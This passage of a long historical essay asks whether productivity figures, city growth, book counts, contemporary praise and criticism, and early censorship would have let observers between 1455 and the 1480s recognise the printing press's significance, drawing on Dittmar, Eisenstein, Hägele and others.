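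Other estimates support this. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870, adjusting for the rise in wages when plague killed workers. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of 2 percent per decade until 1800 and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. An observer in 1500 with perfect accounts of the English economy would have seen stagnation. Growth began a century and a half after Gutenberg. Even then, nobody could have identified printing's direct effect, because productivity was growing more than a hundred times as fast as printing alone would have raised it in the worked example.

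An effect would be hard to find in England, which had so few presses. But Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation*, reaches a similar conclusion about innovation in general. He mentions the copyists who lost work to the press, but thinks no innovation before the Industrial Revolution was powerful enough to raise the very low growth rates of the time by much.

The Industrial Revolution was easier to see in such figures because it involved many sectors at once. In *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution* (2002), Clark describes the usual view that advances in textiles, iron, steam power, shipping, railways and farming together more than doubled the productivity of the British economy. But in *The Secret History of the Industrial Revolution* (2001), he argued that there was no significant break around 1770, where most historians place it. He thought the real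 break came later in the nineteenth century, and that the growth of the 1770s was another local spurt, like those in northern Italy in the fourteenth century and the Netherlands between 1500 and 1660. If he is right, national accounts would have been slow to reveal even the Industrial Revolution, and would have shown several earlier spurts that did not lead to sustained growth.

Dittmar objects that the small-sector argument leaves out benefits outside the book trade. When a merchant learned bookkeeping from a printed manual and ran a better business, the gain was in commerce, not printing. Growth accounting is therefore convincing on the direct effects of printing but cannot identify which gains in other sectors came from books. It does limit how large those gains could have been, since very large ones should have raised productivity somewhere, and in England they did not show up before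 1600. Dittmar compares this to the puzzle about computers, whose benefits economists also struggled to find in productivity figures until the mid-1990s.

### City growth before and after 1500

Dittmar compared cities instead of whole economies. Most early modern cities have no income figures, so he used population. Because more people died in cities than were born there, a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who came mainly for wages and opportunities.

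He gives several reasons why a press might have attracted them. The first known printed mathematics textbook, published at Treviso in 1478, taught commercial arithmetic to young men going into trade, and hundreds of merchants' manuals followed between 1480 and 1550. Printing shops brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together, and drew in booksellers, translators and paper mills. These benefits stayed local because books were heavy and spoiled in the damp. Carrying 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days.

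Dittmar identified the cities with presses from the British Library's catalogue of incunabula and two histories of printing. He took populations from a database of some 2,200 European cities that reached 5,000 inhabitants at some time between 1000 and 1800. He then compared cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not, allowing for other things that affect growth, including a city's size, its country, whether it had a university or a port, whether it was a capital, and how well local institutions protected property.

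The estimates are in log points, which are close to percentages when small. The standard errors measure how uncertain each estimate is. The true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Comparison | Advantage of early printing cities in log points (standard error) | Size at the end of the century, relative to a similar city without an early press |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.07 (0.08) | 7% larger |
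| 1500–1600 | 0.19 (0.06) | 21% larger |
| 1500–1600, same 202 cities followed over time | 0.34 (0.15) | 40% larger |
| 1500–1600, ports among the 202 | 1.39 (0.42) | four times as large |
| 1500–1600, other cities among the 202 | 0.10 (0.15) | 11% larger |
| 1500–1600, using distance from Mainz | 0.58 (0.29) | 78% larger |

An observer in 1500 could not have seen a clear effect of printing in city growth figures. Over the previous century, cities with printing presses had grown only slightly faster than others, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Their clear advantage came in the next hundred years.

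Growth in printing cities probably did speed up after 1500, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than Dittmar suggests. He takes the earlier result as evidence that these cities had no advantage before 1500, but with a standard error of 0.08, the data are also compatible with one as large as the 0.19 he found afterwards. The figure for 1400–1500 also includes a generation in which many of these cities were already printing, since the average printing city got its press in 1476.

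The better-known figure of 60 percent, from the article's abstract, is based on a different estimate from the 0.19. In his VoxEU column, Dittmar gives a growth advantage of 60 percentage points and attaches it to the estimate in the last row of the table, which uses distance from Mainz. That estimate is three times as large as 0.19 and much less certain. Two standard errors on either side give a range from almost no effect to a city more than three times as large. In his article, Dittmar gives the range as 20 to 78 percentage points and attributes between 18 and 68 percent of all European city growth in the sixteenth century to printing. The lower end is easier to believe. In the same analysis, being a capital added 0.95 log points and having an Atlantic port added 0.34, so there were other strong explanations for why cities grew.

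Among the 202 cities that Dittmar could follow from 1300 to 1800, nearly all of the advantage came from ports. Ports with a press grew far more than ports without one, although this comparison rests on 16 ports with presses and 29 without. In the 67 inland printing cities, the advantage was small and could easily have been zero. Dittmar's explanation is that printed business knowledge was worth most where merchants had cheap transport by water. This is plausible, and the result holds when English cities, including London, are left out. But 16 printing ports are few enough that other things they had in common could have greatly affected the result.

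The growth advantage of printing cities also differed widely between countries. In an unadjusted comparison, German printing cities outgrew other German cities by only 0.04 log points between 1500 and 1600, and Italian printing cities outgrew other Italian cities by 0.02. These two countries contained almost half of the printing cities in the comparison. In the Netherlands, printing cities grew more slowly than the rest. Dittmar points to the region's religious wars, which printing had helped cause by spreading the Reformation, so the press may have both helped and harmed city growth. Even in 1600, an observer looking at raw population figures from the places where printing was most common could have concluded that it made no difference.

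Population figures are available only once a century until 1700, so we can tell that the advantage appeared between 1500 and 1600, but not whether an observer could have seen it by 1520 or only in the 1590s.

### The distance from Mainz

Printers may have chosen to work in cities that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, which is something that affects whether a city got a press but has no other connection with its growth. If distance from Mainz meets that condition, any extra growth in cities closer to Mainz must be due to printing.

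The idea fits the history well, because the few people who could cast type carried the craft out of Mainz in person, and no known manual explained it until 1540. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by 1500 by about four percentage points and its growth in the sixteenth century by about two percent. Dividing the effect on growth by the effect on presses gives roughly one half, or the table's 0.58 when the figures aren't rounded.

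As a check, Dittmar repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant result for any of them. This confirms that Mainz was special for the spread of printing, but not that printing was the only reason being near Mainz helped, which the method has to assume. *How the medium shapes the message* (Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo, 2017), which uses the same instrument to study where famous people were born, makes this assumption explicitly, but it is very hard to prove.

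Mainz lies on the Rhine, near the middle of western Europe, so anything else that favoured the middle of the continent after 1500 could look like an effect of printing, although Dittmar adjusts for latitude and longitude. He also considers whether cities near Mainz had more to gain from a press. Northern Italy, for instance, was closer to Mainz than southern Italy and arguably better governed. The estimate remains large if Italy is left out. It also remains large after adjusting for distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, which makes it less likely that the estimate reflects the effects of Protestantism.

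Dittmar's own figures for 1400 to 1500 raise a more serious problem. If distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing, it should not have mattered in that century, when most cities had no press for most of the time. He reports no significant relationship in those years, but the estimated effect of distance was larger than after 1500 (−0.05 compared with −0.03). It falls short of significance only because it is much less precise. Cities near Mainz may already have been growing faster, in which case some of the growth attributed to printing had other causes. An earlier version of his analysis showed the opposite pattern, also without significance, so the data probably cannot settle the matter.

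The claim that benefits stayed local is also open to objection. Zhao argues that because each printer specialized, cities traded books extensively instead of each producing its own. If so, cities without presses benefited too, and comparing them with cities that had presses understates what printing did for Europe as a whole. But this trade also makes it harder to explain why cities with presses pulled ahead. The comparison cities also acquired presses later. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, counts more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities by 1600. His 2011 study therefore measured the advantage of starting early.

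His later work does not rely on Mainz. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold found that cities whose printers issued more books on business education grew faster. They checked the result using the early deaths of printers, which sometimes left the firm to a widow or heir and changed the local book trade for reasons unrelated to the city's prospects. A printer's early death is closer to chance than a city's location, so this is better evidence that what people printed affected growth, though the effect still took much of a century to appear.

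### Counting books

An observer might have preferred to count the books themselves. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated how many books western Europe produced from the sixth century to the eighteenth. For manuscripts, they corrected a sample of surviving ones for the regions and periods it underrepresents. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an estimated print run, which they thought rose from about 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500. They regarded the printed totals as a lower bound because they did not account for lost editions. The manuscript totals are less certain because they depend on so many corrections.

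"Charting the 'Rise of the West'" estimates that western European book production grew by an average of about one percent a year from the sixth through the eighteenth century. Our World in Data quotes the paper's comparison that western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. The increase by 1500 was less dramatic. The blog Purple Motes reads the paper's tables as showing that the first fifty years of printing quite likely produced more books than scribes had in the previous hundred years. This claim is much more modest than the University of Oregon's comparison with every scribe since the fall of Rome, and probably safer.

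AI Impacts used these estimates to test whether printing caused a sudden jump, measured by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. It found jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550, but also jumps of 161 years in 900, 134 years in 1200 and 23 years in 1300, long before Gutenberg. The jumps in 1500 and 1550 are therefore weaker evidence for a printing revolution than they would be on their own.

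Most of these earlier jumps are nearly as large as the ones that followed printing. An observer who applied the test would have raised the alarm over monastic book production in the ninth century, and might well have dismissed the test's result by 1500. This is partly because each figure before 1500 covers a whole century, so a jump of a hundred years or so may have been gradual to anyone living through it. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and says the result is weak evidence about whether annual production jumped. Buringh and van Zanden found that universities, monasteries and the growth of towns explain almost 60 percent of the variation in medieval production, so book numbers could rise a great deal without any new way of making books.

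The change in the growth rate is more convincing, because faster growth that lasts for centuries is hard to dismiss as a temporary fluctuation. Book production doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards. But nobody could have calculated the new rate in 1500, because it depends on figures from the following three centuries.

Jara-Figueroa and colleagues found an effect that took even longer to become visible. They counted births of people famous enough today to have Wikipedia biographies in many languages. Relative to world population, the number was flat for 1,500 years and rose by more than half when printing arrived, mainly because of artists and scientists. Most of the people behind this increase were children or not yet born in 1500. The researchers think printing may have changed whom history remembers, so the rise may partly reflect better records.

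### Which signals to trust

Prices and the number of presses were the only clear leading indicators. They were also the easiest figures for real people to follow, since a bookseller knew prices and a travelling merchant could hear of new presses. From the two together, the observer would have learned that printing worked and that its direct effects were large, but not whether it would matter outside the book trade. Any invention that made one popular product much cheaper could have produced the same figures. Professors' pay was better evidence of wider effects, but only for someone who already suspected that printing was affecting it.

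City growth and the faster doubling of book production lagged behind the printing press by decades at least. They are good evidence for historians, but an observer who waited for them would not have acted until the late sixteenth century, long after the press had helped to divide the Church.

Productivity would have been the most misleading figure, because it is the one people naturally use to judge whether a technology has changed the whole economy. A reasonable person in 1500 could have found no trace of the printing press in perfect national accounts and wrongly concluded that it was a minor improvement in a minor trade.

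## What people said about printing, and how their expectations turned out

People in the first century of printing had no statistics, so they judged the press by the books they saw and the prices they paid. Eisenstein found in *Divine Art, Infernal Machine* (2011) that churchmen and statesmen mostly welcomed printing as a "divine art", though some people suspected black magic, and later generations confused Gutenberg's partner Fust with the legendary Doctor Faustus. There are also legends of hostile monks, crowds who accused printers of witchcraft, and scribes who lost their living. According to Whiki's reading notes, *Eisenstein 2011*, she thought these stories "seem to be baseless" and saw little evidence of outright rejection.

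To judge how much contemporaries recognized about an invention, we need to compare what each of them expected with what happened. Knowing whether they welcomed it isn't enough, because people can welcome an invention with no idea of what it will do, and an opponent can understand it very well.

### What the admirers expected

Piccolomini's letter of 12 March 1455 to Juan de Carvajal, a Spanish cardinal in Rome, is the earliest known description of printed books in Europe. It mentions a "miraculous man" at Frankfurt who seems to have been selling the Bibles. Gandy (2025), in *Introducing the Early European Print collection*, thinks this was more likely Fust than Gutenberg. Piccolomini told Carvajal that he could read the pages without glasses, and offered to try to buy him a copy. He was interested in the quality of the pages and the number of copies, as a buyer would be. An edition of his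 correspondence printed in about 1480 includes the letter, according to Text-inc, a catalogue of the contents of early printed books.

Eisenstein found that many churchmen had long worried about local variations in prayer books and service books, and were enthusiastic about a machine that could remove them. In 1470 the abbots of the Melk reform, a movement to restore older Benedictine discipline, met at Salzburg. They wanted every member monastery to have the same revised liturgical books, which scribes could not have produced in a reasonable time. They told Melchior von Stammheim, an abbot from Augsburg, to negotiate with printers and bring samples and cost estimates to the next meeting.

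*Medienwechsel*, Hägele's essay on early printing in Augsburg, reports that Melchior went further in 1472 and bought a printer's whole workshop for his monastery. He also hoped printing would keep the monks from idleness, the same benefit Trithemius later claimed for copying by hand. Melchior died in early 1474, and his successor closed the press. But the abbots had made a definite forecast about how printing would change worship, and Melchior had spent the monastery's money acting on it.

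Scholars were glad to have more texts, and some of their praise was extravagant. Bussi, who told the pope in 1468 that even paupers could now buy books, was the chief editor for the Rome printers Sweynheym and Pannartz. His remark was in effect advertising, since History of Information traces it to the firm's edition of Saint Jerome's letters, which he had edited himself.

Prices that Hägele collected for one book, a large Latin dictionary called the *Catholicon*, show that Bussi described a fall in prices well before it happened. In 1460 a cleric at Memmingen ordered a handwritten copy, which took seven years to make and cost 44 gulden. The edition that Günther Zainer printed at Augsburg in 1469 cost about 48 gulden, as much as the bishop of Bamberg's physician earned in a year. A Strasbourg edition of 1483 cost four gulden, and one printed at Lyon in 1491 cost two and a half. The price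 of this book had therefore not fallen at all by 1469, but by 1483 it had fallen by about ninety percent, more than the eighty percent Bussi had claimed.

*The war against printing*, an essay by the historian Alexander Lee in Engelsberg Ideas, includes similar tributes from Italy. In 1471 a Venetian doctor, Nicolaus Gupalatinus, called printing a miracle unheard of in earlier ages, and in 1489 Guiniforte Boccaccino of Pavia ranked its inventors with the people who first baked bread. The scholar Benedetto Brugnoli said that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could once copy in a year. That would make a printer at least sixty times as productive as a copyist, which is at least four times the ratio that the Venetian output figures suggest. Lee gives no references, so these quotations are hard to check.

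A few admirers praised printing for more than the number of books it produced. Bartolomeo della Fonte, a Florentine scholar who died in 1513, thought printers could "confer eternity" on a text, because having more copies made it less likely that all of them would be lost. This is close to part of what Eisenstein later called fixity, but della Fonte was thinking of rescuing ancient works and making modern authors famous, not of scholars building on one another's results.

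Bernardino da Feltre, a Franciscan preacher who died in 1494, expected printing to improve people's morals. He said God had shed so much light through print that people no longer had any excuse for sin.

Germans made more modest observations. In 1473 Ulrich Ellenbog, physician to the bishop of Augsburg, wrote in his copy of a devotional book that printers in the city were producing many books of many kinds, in Latin and German. He had noticed the growth of printing in the everyday language, which became an Augsburg speciality. By 1525 the Bavarian historian Johannes Turmair, known as Aventinus, thought the effect had reached education. *Early Modern German Printing* quotes his remark that books were now so cheap and easy to find that they practically tempted everyone into higher learning. (*Early Modern German Printing* (2023) calls the passage euphoric.)

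### What the critics feared

The objections to printing that Eisenstein studied were mainly about the spread of errors, heresy and trash, according to Folgerpedia's *Divine Art/Infernal Machine*, which describes a seminar she taught in 1999. Complaints about errors came early, and often from scholars who used printed books. Lee reports that the humanist Niccolò Perotti complained in 1470 that printed books contained so many errors that the world would be better off without them. In 1481 Gerolamo Squarzafico wrote a letter complaining that printers were illiterate and passed it off as the work of Francesco Filelfo, a famous scholar who had just died.

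The critics had good evidence. Lee describes a first edition of Ovid, printed at Bologna in the early 1470s, that was full of mistakes. A much better one appeared in Rome a few months later, but buyers prized the Bologna edition because it was the first, and the better text was largely forgotten.

Eisenstein considered Vespasiano da Bisticci, a Florentine manuscript dealer, probably the most celebrated opponent of printing. When the press came to Florence, he saw what it meant for his trade, closed his shop and wrote his memoirs. Some of his customers shared his taste, including Federico da Montefeltro, the ruler of Urbino, who preferred manuscripts for their beauty and high value. Eisenstein notes that historians used figures from Vespasiano's memoirs to estimate how fast scribes worked, and that these figures proved entirely untrustworthy.

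The fiercest critic was Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar who copied manuscripts at a small convent on the Venetian island of Murano. Sometime between August 1473 and December 1474, he wrote the doge, Nicolò Marcello, an attack on printing in Latin, and he returned to the subject in an Italian poem about twenty years later. He called the pen a virgin and the press a whore, and asked the doge to banish printing from Venice.

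Filippo complained that the printers were drunken foreigners who had come to take work from scribes. He said their cheap, faulty books would encourage even people who could barely speak everyday Italian to set up as teachers of Latin, and that the love poetry of Ovid and Tibullus would spread vice. His most important charge was that crude Italian translations of the Bible were now on sale. Ordinary people had always relied on priests to explain Scripture, and he feared that even ignorant readers might now try to interpret it for themselves and stray from orthodoxy.

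This was a good forecast. Lee does not say whether Filippo made the argument in the address or in the poem, but even the poem dates from more than twenty years before Luther's Ninety-five Theses. Filippo feared that individual readers would fall into error, but he did not foresee that whole states would leave the Church. He also made the warning alongside several others that came to little, and as a copyist of manuscripts he had an obvious interest in the matter, so the doge had no way of telling which of the charges to take seriously.

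Trithemius's argument about paper, from the 1490s, was much weaker. Eisenstein calls it somewhat illogical, because a copyist could also write on paper and a printer could also print on parchment, as Gutenberg did for about thirty of his Bibles. She thinks Trithemius knew older Christian writings that compared durable parchment with perishable papyrus, so he may have been repeating a traditional point. But printing did depend on paper. Hägele estimates that printing all the incunabula on parchment would have taken some 162 million animal hides.

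Erasmus supposedly made a more practical complaint, that it was easier to become a printer than a baker, though Lee again gives no source. Eisenstein found that authors often began by thanking their printers and ended up disgusted with them, and that few held the same opinion of printing all their lives. A single quotation from an author such as Erasmus may therefore reflect little more than how he felt that year.

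### Lutherans and Bacon

After seeing what printing could do in a religious quarrel, some Protestants concluded that God had sent it for that purpose. Johann Sleidan, a sixteenth-century Protestant historian, took the invention of printing in Germany as proof that God had chosen the Germans for a special mission. He wrote that printing had opened the Germans' eyes and was now enlightening other countries. The University of Oregon's notes quote the passage without citing an edition, but it fits Eisenstein's finding that Lutherans praised the press for freeing Germans from papal rule.

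Bussi, a Catholic, had called printing God's gift to Christendom in 1468, half a century before Lutherans described it as God's weapon against the pope. People who believed the press had a divine purpose saw it as important, but their belief did not help them predict what it would do.

Lutherans were also badly wrong about what would come next. Eisenstein, quoted by Whiki, writes that they saw printing as a sign that the last days were near and that the Antichrist, whom they identified with either the Turks or the pope, would soon be defeated. They did not celebrate it for starting "an indefinitely expanding knowledge industry".

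Bacon wrote in 1620 that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the whole world, in aphorism 129 of *Novum Organum*, his book on scientific method. Eisenstein found that sixteenth-century writers already gave Gutenberg's invention a prominent place when they celebrated new stars, new worlds and the new powers of Western Europeans. Educated Europeans therefore seem to have reached Bacon's opinion gradually, some time between Luther's quarrel with Rome and 1600.

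In the same aphorism, Bacon urged his readers to study the consequences of inventions. When Eisenstein took up the suggestion in 1968, nearly 350 years later, she found few studies of what printing had led to. She later wrote that historians agreed the changes were momentous but always seemed to "stop short of telling us just what they were". People can therefore be right about the scale of a technology's effects without being able to name most of them.

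### Whether the record can be trusted

Most of this testimony comes from people who wrote for a living, and printers decided which of it to publish. Eisenstein points out, in a passage Whiki quotes, that opponents of the press were at a disadvantage because the best means of publicity were "lodged in enemy hands". Bussi worked for a printing firm, and Zainer praised printing in his own books as an ingenious art. If only friends of the press could get into print, we would learn little from counting favourable and unfavourable remarks.

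We can check for this bias by looking at opinions that needed no printer's approval. Piccolomini wrote his in a private letter, Ellenbog wrote his in a note in his own book, and the Melk abbots showed theirs in how they decided to spend money. All were favourable. Printers were also willing to publish criticism if it would sell, as Trithemius found with his treatise in praise of scribes. The bias probably increased the amount of surviving praise, but people outside the trade did welcome printing.

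The record is much less reliable about people who wrote nothing. A copyist who lost his customers in 1480 was unlikely to leave an account of it, so Eisenstein's conclusion that the stories of ruined scribes seem baseless may partly reflect missing evidence. Hägele offers better evidence for that conclusion, showing that many of Augsburg's first printers came from the manuscript trade. Johann Bämler was a successful illuminator before he printed almost 150 editions, Johann Schüßler had worked as a scribe, and Anton Sorg had painted playing cards. But these men succeeded, and a scribe who could not afford type could not have followed them.

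### Gluts and bankruptcies

Anyone who doubted the praise for printing could point to the printers' financial troubles. Scribes usually worked to order, but a printer had to pay for paper and labour before he knew whether anyone wanted the book, and some printers misjudged the market badly.

Sweynheym and Pannartz ran out of money in March 1472. According to the John Rylands Library (2023), they had printed 12,475 volumes, and the last part of a biblical commentary included an appeal to Pope Sixtus IV in which they claimed to have nothing left to live on. History of Information's *Printers Sweynheym and Pannartz Request Financial Assistance* attributes the petition to Bussi and puts the unsold stock at 10,000 volumes, or four-fifths of their output. The figure may be too high, since he was asking for help. Still, Bussi was telling Sixtus that his printers could not sell their books, four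 years after telling the previous pope that even paupers could buy them. Sixtus granted the two men some Church incomes in Mainz, but this did not help them sell the stock, and their partnership ended in 1473.

Printers in Venice also faced a crisis, which the Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017) attributes to overproduction in 1472. Many went bankrupt. Of about a hundred firms that had worked there by 1490, only 23 were active in the following decade, and ten survived to the end of the century.

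Zainer also failed in Augsburg. In 1475 he paid tax on a fortune of 2,800 gulden, which put him among the city's hundred richest taxpayers. In 1478 he lost everything and died, and a chronicler wrote that his body and his goods had gone together. People often compare the 36,000 books he printed with Augsburg's population of just under 20,000, as if he had printed two for every inhabitant.

That comparison makes the glut look worse than it was. Zainer produced the books over about ten years and sold them well beyond the city. Copies of his *Catholicon* reached monasteries in the Tyrol and near Passau soon after he printed it. Eisenstein thinks poor distribution largely caused the early gluts, so printers may have had enough potential readers but no reliable way to reach them.

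The total of 36,000 is also doubtful. According to *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books*, historians have known little about early print runs because the evidence is so scattered, and only a little over 250 editions have a recorded run. Hägele gives an average run of 150 to 250 copies for the years before 1480. At that average, Zainer would have needed between 144 and 240 editions to reach 36,000. Sorg, one of the city's most productive printers, issued 240 in his whole career. The total is possible if Zainer printed unusually long runs or if it includes his calendars, but it may well be too high.

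An observer in 1473 could have explained these failures in two ways. Printing might have been a craze that had already supplied every scholar who wanted a Cicero, or a good invention whose users did not yet know how to sell books. Either would have left printers with warehouses full of unsold books. People could tell which explanation was right only later, by seeing whether others took over when a firm closed.

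Printers in Venice issued 176 editions in the first five years of printing there, about 35 a year. They averaged roughly 70 a year from then until 1480, and about 170 a year over the next two decades. In Augsburg, Sorg and Bämler filled the gap that Zainer left, and two more printers joined them by 1481. People who judged printing by the fate of the printers would have expected it to fade. By about 1480 they could have seen that it was recovering if they had counted new books, but the count would have shown only that the book trade was healthy.

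### Expectations that proved too large

Paper has lasted much better than Trithemius expected. Libraries still hold thousands of books printed on paper before 1501, though none has yet reached the thousand years he allowed for parchment. Parchment did not guarantee survival. Fust and his son-in-law Peter Schoeffer printed their Psalter of 1457 on vellum, and according to Gandy only ten copies remain. Books were lost to damp, insects, war and people who wanted to reuse the material, so the number of copies mattered at least as much as what they were made of.

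Moral ruin did not follow either, at least not in any form historians can identify. Lee leaves the question open and notes that the Venetian Senate did sometimes ban or burn indecent books. But bawdy poetry never made up most of what printers sold. Kohl cites an estimate that almost 45 percent of fifteenth-century printed books were broadly theological, and at least 133 editions were Latin Bibles. The books Italians most often had at home were prayer books, which they kept in the bedroom and seem to have read daily. Both Filippo, who expected readers to become worse, and Bernardino, who expected them to become better, assumed that people quickly become like what they read.

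Printing did displace scribes, but more slowly and less completely than Filippo claimed. Customers went on ordering manuscripts for decades, and Zacharias Callierges, a Cretan scribe who became a printer, went back to copying when his press failed. Printing also created work for type founders, binders, carpenters and proofreaders. Buyers still wanted coloured initials and headings, which craftsmen added by hand, and there were now far more books to decorate. The press eventually took over most book copying, but banning it in 1474 to protect scribes would have destroyed more jobs than it saved.

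The largest error was the belief that printing was a sign of the end of the world. People who thought the last days were close also had no reason to ask what printing would do over the next two hundred years.

The worry that there were too many books, which became common from the mid-sixteenth century, is harder to judge. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gesner published the *Bibliotheca universalis*, a large work that listed other books. In the seventeenth century the English physician Sir Thomas Browne shared this complaint and suggested a new bonfire like the one at the Library of Alexandria. People who worried were right that the number of books was growing, since production kept doubling about every 43 years.

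But Browne underestimated how well readers would cope. From the 1480s printers had been adding running heads, tables of contents and cross-references, which let readers consult a book without reading all of it. Catalogues like Gesner's did the same for whole libraries. Scholars still had too much to read, but they learned more than their predecessors. Those who complained had noticed that the supply of books was growing without limit, and saw it mainly as a nuisance.

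### What almost everyone missed

Religious division was the largest effect of printing within a lifetime of its invention, and of these witnesses only Filippo came close to predicting it before 1517. The churchmen who welcomed the press thought worship would become more uniform if every church had the same texts. Printers could make identical copies of a prayer book, but also of a pamphlet against the pope. The churchmen had wrongly assumed that the people who ordered the printing would always be on their side.

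In Eisenstein's account, one of printing's main effects was that scholars could compare many texts side by side. None of these witnesses seems to have predicted this. Scholars were pleased to own more books, but they tended to value each one separately, as a rescued classic or a cheaper Cicero. Eisenstein argues that scholars moved from writing commentary on a single text to cross-referencing. By the middle of the sixteenth century, even an obscure scholar could own a sizeable collection on one topic.

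People were already comparing texts before anyone described the practice as a consequence of printing. When Melchior's monastery printed a large history of the world in 1474, it employed four scholars to correct the text, and they sent for manuscripts from three other places to compare. Hägele's source is the monastery's advertisement, which mentioned the comparison as a reason to buy the book. The monks saw it as a mark of good workmanship, and nobody appears to have asked what would happen when thousands of readers could compare texts at home.

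The third effect people missed was that knowledge would keep growing with no natural end. Della Fonte came close when he wrote that printed texts would survive, but he valued this mainly for preserving what people already knew. To foresee continued growth, he would have had to imagine each generation correcting the last one's books indefinitely. Early printers issued mostly old texts, so a bookshop in 1490 offered little evidence that this would happen.

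Someone may have written a better forecast that did not survive or that historians have not found. If so, it evidently had little influence on the people whose opinions we have.

### Where recognition stopped

The table places the main witnesses on the four levels: noticing that printing worked (1), seeing its direct effects (2), foreseeing its indirect effects (3) and judging its overall scale in time to act (4).

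| Witness | Date | What he noticed or expected | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccolomini | 1455 | Clear, correct pages in many copies | 1 |
| Bussi | 1468 | Books that paupers could afford | 2 |
| Abbots of the Melk reform | 1470 | The same liturgy in every monastery | 3, for worship only |
| Perotti | 1470 | Books too faulty to be worth having | 2 |
| Ellenbog | 1473 | Many kinds of books, in Latin and German | 2 |
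| Filippo de Strata | 1473–74 and about 1494 | Lay people interpreting the Bible | 3, among several false alarms |
| Trithemius | 1490s | Idle monks and books that would decay | 3, for monastic life only |
| Vespasiano | by 1498 | The end of his own trade | 2 |
| Della Fonte | by 1513 | Texts that would never be lost | 3, in part |
| Aventinus | 1525 | Cheap books drawing everyone into study | 3, already under way |
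| Erasmus | by 1536 | A trade that anyone could enter | 2 |
| Sleidan | sixteenth century | Germans enlightened by God's design | 3, after the event |
| Bacon | 1620 | A changed world | 4, but too late |

Recognition usually stopped at level 2. Within about twenty years of the first printed Bible, observers in Rome, Venice and Augsburg had noticed that books were more plentiful, and several that they were full of mistakes. Anyone in the trade could see this, so noticing it didn't require much foresight.

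Most of the witnesses who reached level 3 got there by thinking about their own work. Abbots thought about worship and monks' daily labour, a scholar about the survival of texts, and a friar about who would explain the Bible. They were often right about the part of life they knew. But to foresee the Reformation, someone would have had to combine Filippo's fear about lay readers, Ellenbog's observation that printers were selling books in German, and the abbots' discovery that a press could quickly put the same text in many places. All three ideas existed by the 1490s, but the people who held them had probably never met.

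Nobody in the table reached level 4 in time. Filippo came closest. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify a ban, and he asked the doge for one when Venice had been printing for only about five years. The doge did not agree, and by 1500 Venetian presses had produced about one in seven of the editions printed in Europe.

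## What rulers and the Church did, and when

What rulers and churchmen did is better evidence of recognition than what people wrote, because their decisions lost them money or drew them into quarrels. Filippo de Strata could call for a ban on printing without losing anything, but a doge who granted one would have lost a growing trade. The evidence is still imperfect, because an authority that did nothing may have seen the change but lacked the means to respond.

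| Date | Decision | What the authority wanted or feared |
|---|---|---|
| 1469 | Venice gives one printer a five-year monopoly | A new trade for the city |
| 1479 | Pope Sixtus IV grants the University of Cologne full powers to censor books | Irreligious books |
| 1485 | The archbishop of Mainz requires approval for translations into German | Lay people misreading Scripture |
| 1487 | Pope Innocent VIII tells all bishops to license books | Books contrary to the faith |
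| 1501 | Pope Alexander VI repeats the order for four German provinces | Books contrary to the faith |
| 1515 | Pope Leo X and the Fifth Lateran Council require a licence for every printed work | Errors of faith and morals, and attacks on prominent people |
| 1520 | Leo X bans everything by Luther, including future works | Heresy |
| 1535 | Francis I forbids all printing in France, then backs down | Heresy and sedition |
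| 1559 | Pope Paul IV issues the first Roman Index of forbidden books | Heretical authors and their printers |

### Early patrons

In September 1469 Venice gave Johannes of Speyer, a German printer, the sole right to print in the city and its territories. Kostylo (2008), in *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469*, calls this the first known printing privilege from a European government. Venice had been granting monopolies to immigrants with new skills since the fourteenth century, and Kostylo doubts that the councillors foresaw what this one would lead to, even though they wrote that the innovation was "unique and particular to our age".

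She argues that Venice would never have become Europe's fastest-growing centre of publishing if the monopoly had lasted its full five years. But Johannes died within months, officials let the privilege lapse, and by 1480 at least fifty printers had worked in the city. The state began to supervise the content of books only in 1515, and even then it mainly wanted correct editions that would sell.

Rudolf von Scherenberg, prince-bishop of Würzburg, had a clearer idea of what he wanted from the press. In 1477 he commissioned a printed guide so that priests could correct their own service books by hand. In 1479 he had three printers from Strasbourg produce a corrected prayer book instead. In 1483, 250 copies of the guide were still in stock. In *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, Kawohl argues that Rudolf cared more about uniform texts than cheap ones.

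Churchmen who paid for uniformity did not always understand how the press produced it. At Regensburg in 1485, clergy proofread every copy of a new missal separately and thanked God for the miracle that all of them matched. At Freising two years later, several people checked a whole edition the same way. Some checking made sense because printed copies could differ, as McKitterick has shown, but these clergy were still treating each book as if a scribe had written it.

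Rudolf also used print in politics. During a feud over an inheritance, he sent messengers to nearby cities to read out his printed broadsheets and post them in public. He therefore knew from his own experience that one person could use print to put the same argument before several cities at once.

### Licences before Luther

The earliest known proposal to censor the press was meant to prevent faulty texts, not heresy. In 1470 Perotti, who thought printed books had too many errors to be worth having, suggested that the pope have editions of the classics checked before they were printed.

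Religious censorship of print began at Cologne. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Censorship of Books*, Sixtus IV praised the university there in March 1479 for its zeal in stopping irreligious books. Berthold von Henneberg, archbishop of Mainz, gave much fuller reasons for his own order of 22 March 1485. He forbade anyone to translate a book into German, or to sell a translation, unless scholars at Mainz or Erfurt had approved it. Offenders risked excommunication, fines and the loss of their books.

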